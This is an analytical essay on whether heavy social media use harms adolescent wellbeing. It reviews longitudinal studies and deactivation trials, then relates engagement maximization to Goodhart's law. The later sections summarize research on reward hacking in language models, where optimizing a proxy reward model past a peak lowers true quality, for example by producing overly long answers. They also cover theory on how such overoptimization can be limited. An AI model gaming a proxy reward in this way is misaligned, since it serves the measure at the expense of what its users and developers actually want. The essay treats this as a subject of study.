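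A larger survey would only measure the same misleading curve more precisely, without showing whether heavy use lowers wellbeing or people with lower wellbeing are more likely to become heavy users. To separate these explanations, researchers have followed people for years as their use changes, and have run experiments in which randomly chosen participants reduce their use.

### Social media use and mental health a year later

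Following teenagers over time can help show whether social media harms them or unhappiness drives them to it, because the cause should come first. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 Melbourne students who had joined the study in Grade 3. From age 12 to 18, the students reported how long they spent on social media on a normal school day, and the researchers compared these answers with the students' mental health a year later. The controls included the previous year's depression, anxiety, sleep, bullying, parental support and social media use.

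The researchers fitted a model that predicts each student's chance of a problem from their daily hours on social media and their background. They used it to estimate how common the problem would be if every student spent less than an hour a day on social media, and again if every student spent more than two hours. The next table shows the difference as extra cases per 100 students, with 95% confidence intervals.

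| More than 2 hours, compared with less than 1 | High depressive symptoms | Poor wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| All students, ages 12 to 18 | 6.3 (2.7 to 9.9) | 4.9 (1.1 to 8.6) |
| Girls, ages 12 to 13 | 10.8 (2.7 to 18.9) | 10.6 (2.8 to 18.4) |
| Boys, ages 12 to 13 | 7.2 (0.7 to 13.7) | 6.2 (−1.1 to 13.4) |

Among all students, about 28 in 100 would have high depressive symptoms with heavy use, compared with about 22 in 100 with light use. Where the researchers found added risk after age 13, it was about half as large as at 12 and 13. For anxiety, heavy use at 12 and 13 was associated with 6.5 extra cases per 100 boys and almost none among girls, although girls are usually thought to be more affected.

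The larger effect at 12 and 13 is plausible, but selection is hardest to rule out at those ages. Few students that young spent more than two hours a day on social media in the mid-2010s, so those who did were unusual. For instance, a girl who reaches puberty early may both go online more and feel worse a year later, and the researchers did not control for puberty. The intervals for this age group are also wide enough to include the average effect for all ages.

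The results on whether harm starts at low levels of use differ by outcome. Compared with less than an hour a day, one to two hours was associated with 3.3 extra cases of poor wellbeing per 100 students, two thirds of the difference for heavy use. For depressive symptoms, the published figures imply less than one extra case per 100 at one to two hours, so nearly all the added risk came above two hours.

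The study can't test whether wellbeing rises at low levels of use. Too few students reported no use, so the researchers combined them with students who used social media for up to an hour. If non-users are worse off than light users, as they are in PISA, including them lowers the comparison group's average wellbeing and makes heavy use look less harmful.

### Changes within the same person

Researchers can only control for what they measure. Another approach compares each child with their own average. If a girl usually spends an hour a day on social media but spent two when she was 11, researchers check whether she had more symptoms at 12 than is normal for her. Anything in her life that stays the same, such as a depressed mother or a poor neighbourhood, doesn't affect the comparison.

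Jason Nagata and colleagues compared children's social media use with their own usual level in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2025, using data from an American project that follows more than 10,000 children. When children used social media more than was usual for them, they had more depressive symptoms a year later. After Babel gives the standardized coefficients as 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12) for use at ages 10 to 11 and 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) for use a year later. Unusually high symptoms did not predict heavier use afterwards.

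In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on social media use in adolescence* (2025), the psychologist Chris Ferguson said the effects were so small that they were probably statistical noise, and that paediatricians should not waste time asking patients about social media. If he meant chance, that is unlikely for the second coefficient, whose interval is far from zero. A more serious objection is that in a sample this large, a slight bias can also produce a significant result. For example, a child who changes schools may spend more time online and become sadder in the same year. Comparing her with her own average does not remove an influence that changes along with her use.

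Ferguson is right that the effect is small. A child whose use is one SD above their own norm would have symptoms about a tenth of an SD above their own norm a year later. After Babel calls this effect medium-sized, based on a guideline for this type of model. The guideline shows how the effect compares with others from similar models, but not whether a parent or child would notice it.

Vijayakumar and colleagues compare their results with those of a British study by Orben and colleagues, which also looked at changes within a person. Girls who increased their social media use between the ages of 11 and 13 were less satisfied with their lives a year later, but girls who did so between 14 and 18 were not. For boys, the link appeared at 14 and 15. In both the British and Australian studies, girls were most vulnerable in their early teens, but the results for boys differed. Several other longitudinal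 studies have found no differences by age.

### The dispute over which comes first

To support her view that poor mental health comes before heavy social media use, Odgers has cited three studies, which After Babel examines.

The first, by Puukko and colleagues, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents for six years. Depressive symptoms predicted small increases in social media use, but use did not predict symptoms. The blog After Babel objects that the researchers asked how often the teenagers chatted, posted and followed friends, not how many hours they spent on social media. That is a good reason not to apply the result to someone who scrolls through videos all evening, but the result still counts against the idea that every kind of social media use makes teenagers depressed.

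Odgers also cites the meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which includes 24 longitudinal studies. It found no significant effect in either direction. The estimated effect of social media use on later distress was −0.04, and the effect of distress on later use was 0.00.

Her best evidence comes from Heffer and colleagues, who surveyed 597 Canadian students twice, a year apart. Among girls, depression predicted later social media use (0.131), but use did not predict later depression. Among boys, the estimate for use predicting depression was slightly larger (0.145), but its confidence interval started at exactly zero, just missing the usual threshold for significance. After Babel reasonably says that such a near miss is not evidence of no effect. It is less convincing when it cites the correlation of about 0.25 between use in the first year and depression in the second, which would also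 appear if depressed teenagers used social media more and were still depressed a year later.

After Babel counters these studies with Nagata's and two others. Riehm and colleagues followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and controlled for their mental health a year before measuring social media use. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media were 1.6 times as likely as non-users to have symptoms such as anxiety and depression at the next survey. Grund and Luciana, using the same American data as Nagata, found that anxiety and depression at about age 9 did not predict social media use at about 13. After Babel counts all three studies as showing that use predicts later depression, but according to its own description, Grund and Luciana tested only the opposite direction.

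The evidence that heavy use precedes lower wellbeing is therefore somewhat better than Odgers suggests, but it doesn't rule out reverse causation. Haidt and Rausch accept that some studies have found heavier use following a fall in wellbeing. They also cite a study of younger children in which screen time and depression each predicted the other. If heavy use and low wellbeing each contribute to the other, use explains only part of the lower wellbeing that surveys find among heavy users.

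Longitudinal methods can also mislead. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments, then estimates the same effects without using the random assignment. Both comparing different people and tracking the same people over time gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The participants were adults followed for weeks rather than years, so studies of teenagers may not share these errors. But we can't assume that unmeasured differences always exaggerate the harm.

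### Experiments that cut use

In an experiment, chance decides who gives up a product, so those who give it up should not differ systematically from those who keep it. Besides the two experiments by Allcott and colleagues, the main evidence comes from an earlier Facebook experiment by Hunt Allcott and three colleagues (2020), a trial by Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, 2025), and a meta-analysis by Burnell, Meter and colleagues (*The effects of social media restriction*, 2025).

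| Experiment | People | What they gave up | Gain in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, published in 2020 | 1,637 | Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 SD |
| Facebook, autumn 2020 | 17,802 | Facebook for five more weeks than the control group | 0.060 SD |
| Instagram, autumn 2020 | 13,480 | Instagram for five more weeks than the control group | 0.041 SD |
| Castelo and colleagues | 467 | Internet on their phones for two weeks | 0.45 (not in the same units) |
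| Burnell and colleagues, 32 studies | 5,544 | Some or all social media | 0.17 SD |

All of these results are in the same direction, but most of the effects are small. Allcott and colleagues calculate that giving up Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times as much. The Instagram result was also no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

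The two 2020 experiments are the most informative because of their size and their control group. Meta, which ran the study jointly with outside academics, deactivated every participant's account for the first week. It then reactivated the accounts of the control group, who received $25, while the others received $150 and stayed off until the election. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, which makes it less likely that one group reported feeling better to please the researchers. However, this design measures only the effect of staying off for weeks two to six.

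Both experiments have a selection problem. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study, and only those willing to quit for $25 a week could join. Anyone who depends on Facebook to keep in touch with family would probably have refused, so those who joined may have had less to lose by leaving. The researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones and found that about three quarters of the time saved on Facebook, and all of the time saved on Instagram, went to other apps. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the Instagram experiment about screen time in general, because it compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. The largest gain, 0.111 SD, was among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. This matches common worries about young women, but the researchers had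 not planned that comparison in advance.

### Why one trial found a much larger effect

Castelo and colleagues tested a much broader restriction, using an app to block all internet access on participants' phones. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. Half began at once and the rest waited two weeks. In the first group, average phone use fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, and people spent more time seeing others in person, exercising and being outdoors. They rated their mood at 6.6 out of 10 on average in short text-message surveys, compared with 6.0 for those still waiting, a difference of 0.33 SD.

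The headline figure of 0.45 is the average improvement divided by the SD of people's improvements, whereas the other effects in the table are divided by the SD of people's scores, so they can't be compared directly. Scores vary more than improvements do if people who start out happy mostly stay happy. If the correlation between scores before and after were 0.8, for example, 0.45 would be equivalent to a gain of only 0.28 SD in scores, which would still be larger than the effect of leaving Facebook.

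Only 119 of the 467 participants had the block switched on for at least 10 of the 14 days, and about 30% did not complete the second survey. The gain among those who kept to it was only slightly larger (0.50) than in the whole group (0.45), so the others must have improved nearly as much. Some of them had the block on for part of the time, which may have been enough to help. Or people may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. The waiting group did not improve while it waited, so signing up was not enough by itself, but those people had no reason yet to expect a change.

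Participants in trials that cut off internet or social media access always know they have lost it, so their expectations may affect the wellbeing they report. In 2020 Meta ran its own test, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to Haidt and Rausch, Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta had an obvious interest in doing so, but the concern is real, because people who have read for years that social media is bad for them might expect to feel better without it.

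Cutting back on social media does not improve wellbeing in every trial. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes new studies that asked young adults to limit social media to 30 minutes a day. Most didn't keep to the limit, and those who did improved no more than people who carried on as usual. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites an earlier trial by Vally and D'Souza in which people became lonelier and less happy while they abstained.

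### Short trials and missing teenagers

Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that reducing social media use raised wellbeing by an average of 0.088 SD, with a confidence interval that included zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that this average mixes very short trials with longer ones. They cite a reanalysis in which wellbeing fell by 0.175 SD in trials shorter than a week and rose by 0.156 SD in longer ones. People who stop for a day or two may go through withdrawal, feeling restless and cut off, which shows little about the long-term effects of social media. But Burnell and colleagues analyzed more studies and found no consistent difference between shorter and longer trials.

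Every study in the meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues used college students or other adults, with an average age of 23, so Haidt and Rausch go beyond the evidence when they conclude from these trials that cutting down for a week or longer improves adolescents' mental health. They also highlight a trial that recruited 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 and asked some of them to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Depression and anxiety fell, but few of the participants can have been of school age, and none were 12 or 13, the ages at which the Australian study found the greatest risk.

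### Quitting while everyone else stays

People who quit social media in these experiments still have friends who use it, so what they miss by leaving can hide some of the harm it does. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving wellbeing, argues in *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026* (2026) that trials of quitting are therefore a poor test of social media's overall effect.

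The institute prefers a 2022 study by Luca Braghieri and colleagues of Facebook's rollout to American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook reached some colleges earlier than others, so the researchers could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had it and colleges that didn't yet. Its arrival lowered mental health by 0.085 SD. The institute says this is about as large as the gain it found from giving cash to people in extreme poverty. If an effect of that size applied to hundreds of millions of users, it would be important even though few of them would notice it.

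This study is also evidence about the rising side of the curve, since whole colleges went from no Facebook to some. If moderate use were generally good for people, Facebook's arrival should have improved mental health, or at least not harmed it, but the study found harm. Light users could then score better than non-users in surveys because of selection or because being left out is harmful. However, Facebook had no news feed at the time, and college students in 2004 were not a cross-section of the public. The study is therefore stronger evidence that one early network did harm than it is for any estimate of the effect of today's apps.

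Haidt and Rausch also cite several studies of the spread of fast internet. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, mostly among young people and especially among women and girls. In England, the effect on teenagers' wellbeing was strongest among those who used social media for more than five hours a day. However, an American study of 2000 to 2008 found that wellbeing rose and suicides fell. The researchers attributed this mainly to better local economies. Fast internet brings jobs, games and pornography as well as social media, so these studies can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

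### What the experiments reveal about the shape of the curve

An average gain from quitting is compatible with an inverted U. On the invented curve from the start, where wellbeing peaks at two hours a day, quitting from two hours lowers wellbeing by 0.2 points, quitting from four hours leaves it unchanged, and quitting from six raises it by 0.6. In a trial with equal numbers of each group, the average gain would be 0.13 points, or about 0.07 SD if scores have an SD of 2 points, which is close to the Facebook result. The average would be the same if every participant gained 0.13 points from quitting, so it can't distinguish between these two cases.

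The two possibilities differ in who benefits, so comparing the effects on heavy and light users should distinguish them. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in effects between people above and below the median for use of either platform. This is only weak evidence against the inverted U, because even many of the heavier users may have been far from the extremes. In the control group, the people whose phones the researchers tracked averaged only 51 minutes a day on Facebook and 25 on Instagram. However, a smaller trial by Turel and colleagues, with 555 people, found that a break from social networking sites reduced stress most among excessive users.

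A more direct test is to assign some people to quit and others to cut down. If moderate use is best, those who cut down should do better. In *Finding the "Sweet Spot" of Smartphone Use* (2022), Brailovskaia, Delveaux and colleagues randomly divided 619 German smartphone users into three groups. For one week, 200 people gave up their phones, 226 used them for an hour less each day, and 193 changed nothing. The researchers then followed them for four months and concluded that most benefits were stronger and lasted longer in the group that cut down. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Fewer smartphones, more well-being* (2022), Brailovskaia says "there may be an optimal daily usage time".

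The published comparisons between the groups don't establish that cutting down works better than quitting. The two groups never differed significantly on life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Only those who cut down did significantly better than the control group, by about 0.25 SD on each measure, and only after four months. The difference between those who quit and the control group fell somewhat short of significance. At four months, life satisfaction was about a third of a point higher among those who cut down than among those who quit, with a confidence interval from 1.64 points in favour of cutting down to 0.95 in favour of quitting. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier* describes both groups as having improved relative to the control group.

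Timing is a further problem, because after four months all the participants were free to use their phones as they liked. Compared with before the experiment, those who had quit reported using their phones for 38 minutes a day less, and those who had cut down reported 45 minutes less. Because these reductions are so similar, any difference in wellbeing would have more to do with how people had changed their habits than with how much they now used their phones. Perhaps a small change is easier to keep up. The figures are also people's own estimates, which contain errors.

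The groups' use differed most during the week of the experiment, when some people had no phone and others had cut their use by only an hour a day. At the end of that week, their life satisfaction was almost identical. But the confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.23 SD in each direction, so the trial could easily have missed a real peak. On the invented curve, someone who uses a phone for three hours a day gains 0.05 points by cutting down to two and loses 0.15 by quitting, a difference of 0.2 points, or 0.1 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, eight times as many as quit in the German trial.

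Comparing separate trials of cutting down and quitting doesn't settle the matter either. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a review of earlier studies, includes three trials in which limiting use had no significant benefits and two by Hunt and colleagues in which it reduced depression, though in one of those only among people who were highly depressed at the start. Trials with the same limit can also change people's use by very different amounts, because a 30-minute limit is a large cut for someone who spends five hours a day on social media and no cut for someone who spends 20 minutes.

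### An experiment that could trace the curve

To trace a dose-response curve, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several levels of use, such as none, half an hour, one hour, two, four and six hours a day. Software on the phone would enforce and record the hours, and the experiment would have to last long enough for any withdrawal to pass. The researchers would compare people by the level they were assigned, even if some cheated, because those who keep to a limit may differ from those who don't. With 1,600 people at each of six levels, the experiment would need nearly 10,000 participants. Detecting differences of 0.05 SD would take four times as many.

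Everyone in such an experiment would still have friends who used the product as before. To measure what happens when a whole group changes, researchers would have to assign entire schools or circles of friends to the same level of use. That would require even more participants, because classmates tend to resemble each other and so provide less independent information. If each person also spent a month at each of several levels, in random order, the researchers could test whether wellbeing peaks at different levels for different people, provided that one month's effects did not carry over into the next.

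Few parents or ethics committees would let researchers raise a 13-year-old's social media use from one hour a day to six. Researchers could instead recruit people who already spend six hours a day and assign them to stay there or cut down to four, two, one or none. This would trace the falling side of the inverted U for heavy users. Tracing the rising side would require non-users who are willing to start, and the result would apply only to people like them. Teenagers whose parents forbid social media might join the study, but those who dislike it would probably refuse.

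## What a bending curve implies for maximizing engagement

No study has shown that the curve for smartphone use is a dose-response curve. Suppose for the sake of argument that it is, and that the coefficients Przybylski and Weinstein published for weekday use describe what each hour does to an English 15-year-old. Wellbeing on their 14-to-70 scale is then

W(h) = a + 0.23h − 0.06h²

which peaks at about 1 hour 55 minutes a day. The slope at h hours is 0.23 − 0.12h. For someone on one hour a day, a little more use raises wellbeing at a rate of 0.11 points per hour, while for someone on three hours it lowers wellbeing at a rate of 0.13. A company that tested a new feature only on light users would correctly find that the extra use was good for them, and would get the direction wrong if it assumed the same for heavy users.

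Because the slope keeps changing, each full hour has a different effect from the one before:

| Daily use rises from | Change in wellbeing (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 hour | +0.17 |
| 1 to 2 hours | +0.05 |
| 2 to 3 hours | −0.07 |
| 3 to 4 hours | −0.19 |
| 4 to 5 hours | −0.31 |
| 5 to 6 hours | −0.43 |
| 6 to 7 hours | −0.55 |

Wellbeing falls by about 1.6 points, or 0.16 SD, between the peak and seven hours. Przybylski and Weinstein also fitted a separate straight line above the peak, which falls by 0.53 points per hour. Over the same range, that line gives a drop of 2.7 points, or 0.28 SD.

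The two estimates differ even more, in relative terms, near the peak. From two hours to three, the quadratic gives a loss of 0.07 points and the straight line gives 0.53, more than seven times as much. A quadratic is nearly flat around its peak regardless of the data there, so it makes the loss from the first hour past the peak look small. If the decline steepens, a straight line overstates that loss because it averages the larger later losses with the smaller early ones. The true loss probably lies between the two estimates.

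### From one user to the average

A company has many users, and they differ in how long they spend on their phones. Let μ be their average hours and σ the standard deviation of those hours. The average of h is μ. The average of h² is μ² + σ², because the variance σ² equals the average of h² minus μ². Putting these into the formula gives

Average wellbeing = a + b1·μ + b2·(μ² + σ²)

Since b2 is negative, a wider spread of hours lowers average wellbeing even when average use stays the same. If everyone spends exactly two hours, average wellbeing is 0.22 points higher than with no use. If the average is two hours but σ is 1.5 hours, the benefit shrinks to less than 0.09 points, because the heavy users lose more than the light users gain.

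Suppose a redesign adds an hour to everyone's daily use, so that μ rises from 2 to 3 while σ stays the same. Average wellbeing changes by 0.23 − 0.06·(9 − 4) = −0.07 points, or 0.007 SD. No user would notice a change that small. But if scores follow a bell curve and all shift down by this amount, about 1,300 more people per million will fall below the previous cutoff for the lowest tenth.

The loss is larger if the increase is uneven. A more engaging feed might lengthen everyone's use by half, adding 30 minutes for someone on one hour and three hours for someone on six. If σ starts at 1.5 hours, it rises to 2.25, and average wellbeing falls by 0.24 points instead of 0.07. When use grows in proportion like this, average wellbeing peaks when average use is 1 hour 14 minutes. A company that kept increasing use until the average reached 1 hour 55 minutes, the best amount for each person, would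 therefore have passed the point where average wellbeing is highest.

On this curve, a company that raises average use from two hours to three makes its users worse off on average, but that harm isn't necessarily serious just because the curve bends. Its size depends on how much the company raises use and on how many of the added hours come from people who already spend a lot of time on their phones.

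### Why a test of each feature would miss the decline

Companies usually raise engagement in small steps. If each new feature adds six minutes a day for people who spend three hours on their phones, their wellbeing falls by 0.014 points, or 0.0014 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Detecting the extra six minutes of use would take only about 3,500 people per group, if daily hours of use have a standard deviation of 1.5.

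The company would therefore detect each gain in engagement but none of the losses in wellbeing. Fifty such features would take a user from two hours a day to seven. After every test, the company could truthfully report no measurable effect on wellbeing, although the total loss would be 1.55 points.

### The same formula in the laboratory

Without the constant a, the phone curve is h·(0.23 − 0.06h). Gao and colleagues found that the true score R followed the same form, R(d) = d·(α − β·d), when they picked the best of many answers by a proxy score. On any curve of this form, the benefit is gone at twice the distance to the peak, which is 3 hours 50 minutes for phone use.

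The laboratory curve is much better evidence about optimization than the English survey curve. Gao and colleagues applied more and more selection to the same language model and measured the true score at each stage, so the selection caused the movement along the curve. In the English survey, nobody's hours changed. Gao and colleagues also settled on their formula using results from selection among up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, whereas the English curve has not passed any such test.

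As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they really want, because a large reward model stood in for human judgment. The distance d also can't be converted into hours, so the experiment can't show the level of phone use at which wellbeing would peak.

How the true score fell depended on the method of optimization. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning, adjusting it step by step towards higher proxy scores, the true score followed d·(α − β·log d), which bends down more gently than the quadratic. The effect of engagement on wellbeing may also depend on how a company increases it. An extra hour of use gained by showing better videos may harm the user less or more than one gained by sending more notifications.

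Gao and colleagues explain the fall using the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and strong optimization then produces answers that are far too long. They had seen this happen in other experiments.

### What later experiments found

The rise and fall appears in many other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found an inverted U even with methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

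Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and they trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons between answers. The best achievable true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the square-root formula, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

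Their theory also has a case in which further optimization eventually stops helping but does not, on average, make things worse. This happens when the proxy is the best possible estimate of the goal given the data. Harm requires a proxy that overestimates the value of the options that score highest. Hours of use are not an estimate of wellbeing, and they don't account for the effects of heavy use. If the phone curve were causal and a company maximized 0.23h − 0.06h² instead of h, it would have no reason to increase use past the peak.

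### When optimizing a proxy becomes useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out mathematically when a proxy fails. In their model, each of many options has a value for the goal, G, and a score on the measure, M = G + ξ, where ξ is a discrepancy unrelated to G. For a social media company, the options might be versions of a feed, where G is how much a version benefits its users and M is how much engagement it gets. The company keeps only the versions with the highest engagement.

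What happens to G depends on how often very large discrepancies occur:

| Values of the goal | Discrepancies | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential (large ones are rare) | Rises, then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law (very large ones are much less rare) | Rises, then falls |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimization is useless and a strong one when it is harmful.

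Suppose options are worth between 0 and 1, the discrepancy between an option's score and its worth follows a power law, and a company considers only options that score above 2. An option worth 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 1 to qualify, and a worthless option needs at least 2. Under a power law, options that need a larger discrepancy tend to overshoot the threshold by more. For one typical power law, the qualifying options worth 1 score 2.67 on average, while the worthless ones score 3.33. If the company raises the threshold, it will tend to keep the worthless options and drop the good ones.

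In this case the average goal eventually falls back to what the company would have got by choosing at random, which erases the earlier gains but leaves users no worse off than that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy does depend on the goal. If extreme discrepancies are most common among the worst options, stricter selection can make the outcome worse without limit.

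They also give a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be when large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are common. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would consider excellent, the limit is picking from about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Picking safely from the top 1% requires 0.99995. No one has found a correlation between engagement and wellbeing anywhere near these. But the rule assumes heavy-tailed discrepancies, and researchers don't know whether those between engagement and wellbeing are heavy-tailed.

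El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a small simulation of a recommender whose users come to like whatever they have been shown. The test used to choose the algorithm was based on an underestimate of this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best test score had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best one available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as evidence about real platforms, but it shows how badly the top-scoring algorithm can perform when a test relies on one wrong assumption about users.

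### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

On the phone curve, wellbeing depends only on hours, so the discrepancy between the two can't be independent of either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It also adds a category, benign Goodhart, in which the measure and the goal are no longer correlated among the top options, but the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter.

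If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the result is benign however the two are related. Jointly normal variables can't produce an inverted U, because the expected goal is then a straight-line function of the measure and can't rise and then fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also examine a case in which large discrepancies follow a power law and occur mainly when the value of the goal is low. The goal then falls towards its minimum as optimization continues, and, surprisingly, it falls faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer. In one version of their formula, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and in a version with rarer extremes it cuts it to a sixteenth. So to judge its risk, a company needs to know both how often engagement and benefit differ widely and whether this happens mostly with the features that are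 worst for users.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how little information a proxy can contain about what its designer wants, there is some such proxy that, optimized by a limited amount, does better than acting in ignorance. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that optimizes such a proxy without limit does catastrophically badly. The theorem shares its name with Przybylski and Weinstein's hypothesis about screen use but is not about screens. It shows that a right amount of optimization exists but gives no way to calculate it.

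The catastrophe result fits phone use poorly. It assumes that we can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another, except perhaps within a narrow group of similar outcomes. But how people feel at five hours of phone use a day is a good guide to how they would feel at six.

### Whether this is extremal Goodhart

Demski and Garrabrant compare extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which means predicting beyond the data, as opposed to filling in gaps between known points.

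Many people already use social media heavily. In PISA, about 18% of girls and 15% of boys reported more than five hours of it on a weekday. A company can therefore find out how its heaviest users feel without pushing others to use it that much. If the curve is causal, the company can see the decline in advance by surveying those users. It would miss the decline only if it had studied light users alone or fitted a straight line to everyone. This would still be extremal Goodhart of the kind in which the decision-maker's model is too simple, but it is the easiest kind to avoid.

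The formula is less reliable beyond the hours that people commonly report. Extending the phone curve to 16 hours, roughly a whole waking day, gives an estimated wellbeing 1.2 SD below the peak. Relying on that estimate would be the same mistake as predicting heavy users' wellbeing from data on light users.

A feed's content can also become extreme while people's hours of use stay within the normal range. The English teenagers chose their own hours on the apps of the mid-2010s. A feed that a company has selected for engagement over thousands of rounds may be unlike anything they had used, just as the reward models in the laboratory ended up scoring answers unlike any in their training data. The more worrying form of extremal Goodhart therefore seems more likely to apply to what a feed contains than to how long people use it.

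The other explanations of the curve imply different failures:

| What produces the survey curve | What happens as a company raises hours | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A causal inverted U | Light users gain at first, then everyone loses | Extremal Goodhart, visible in existing data |
| Selection alone | Nobody's wellbeing changes | Causal Goodhart |
| Harm from the first hour, with worse-off non-users | Wellbeing falls throughout | A proxy that was wrong from the start |
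| Differences in what people do online | It depends on how the company adds the hours | Causal Goodhart, or extremal if the content is new |

Even if the curve shows the effect of use on wellbeing, it describes hours that people chose for themselves. A company that adds hours with notifications may remove whatever made the chosen hours worthwhile. It would then be making a causal error, by assuming that added hours have the same effect as chosen ones, in addition to the extremal error of pushing use past the point where it helps.

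Each failure needs a different solution. More data on heavy users helps with a curve that bends, but only an experiment can rule out selection.

### Stopping when the peak is uncertain

If wellbeing falls once engagement passes a certain point, the obvious remedy is to stop increasing engagement before then. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance where optimization starts to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal precisely, and that they should therefore stop early and leave a safety margin.

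Wellbeing is easier to measure than everything people might want from an AI system, but the amount of use at which it peaks is still uncertain. For weekday smartphone use, the 95% confidence interval for b1 runs from 0.08 to 0.38. If b2 is held at −0.06, the peak could fall between 40 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes. This range doesn't account for the doubts about controls and selection.

A rough estimate of the peak is good enough, because most of the harm comes from increasing use without ever stopping. On this curve, stopping x hours away from the peak lowers wellbeing by 0.06·x² points. If a company aimed for 1 hour 55 minutes and the true peak were at either end of that range, wellbeing would be only 0.09 points, or 0.01 SD, below the peak.

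Under the same formula, stopping an hour too early lowers wellbeing by as much as stopping an hour too late, so uncertainty alone is no reason to leave a safety margin. On the two separate lines that Przybylski and Weinstein fitted, it would even be better to err towards more use, since wellbeing rises by 0.80 points per hour below the peak and falls by only 0.53 above it. A better reason for a margin than uncertainty is that the evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall. If light users feel better than non-users only because of selection, stopping early does no harm, while stopping late still does.

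Developers of language models often limit optimization with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like early stopping. The penalty did not change the true score at a given distance from the original model, but it made training level off sooner. A company could similarly subtract a penalty for long hours from the engagement it tries to maximize. This would change where use levels off, but would not by itself improve the hours before that point.

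Marklund and colleagues note that any such limit also restricts how much good a system can do. On a feed, people whose wellbeing is still rising when they reach the limit would lose out.

### Different limits for different people

In the earlier example, where half of all teenagers do best at zero hours and half at four, a common limit of two hours leaves everyone two hours from their own peak. If every curve bends as the phone curve does, each teenager loses 0.06·2² = 0.24 points. That is over three times the average loss from adding an hour of use to everyone's day, so personal limits could help more than getting the average right.

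Each person's peak is hard to find. Suppose someone rates their wellbeing every day, and the ratings have a day-to-day standard deviation of 5 points. If two extra hours of use lowered their wellbeing by 0.24 points, they would need about 6,800 days at each level of use, or nearly 19 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the effect were ten times as large, 68 days at each level would be enough. Personal experiments can therefore work for people whom heavy use affects strongly, who also have the most to gain from a limit. For everyone else, a company would have to rely on what it knows about similar users.

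### Choosing at random among good options

Demski and Garrabrant discuss another way to optimize without going to extremes, the quantilizer, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. It starts from a set of options that people have reason to trust on average, such as feed designs that experienced staff might plausibly launch. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of those at random.

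Unlike choosing the top option, this puts a useful limit on overestimation. If the proxy's average error over the trusted set is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. The worst case is when all of the error falls on the options it might pick. Suppose a company predicts how 1,000 designs will affect wellbeing, with an average error of 0.01 points. If it picks at random from the top 100, it will overestimate the benefit by at most 0.1 points on average. If it takes the single best design, the limit is 10 points, which is more than a standard deviation on the English scale and too large to be useful.

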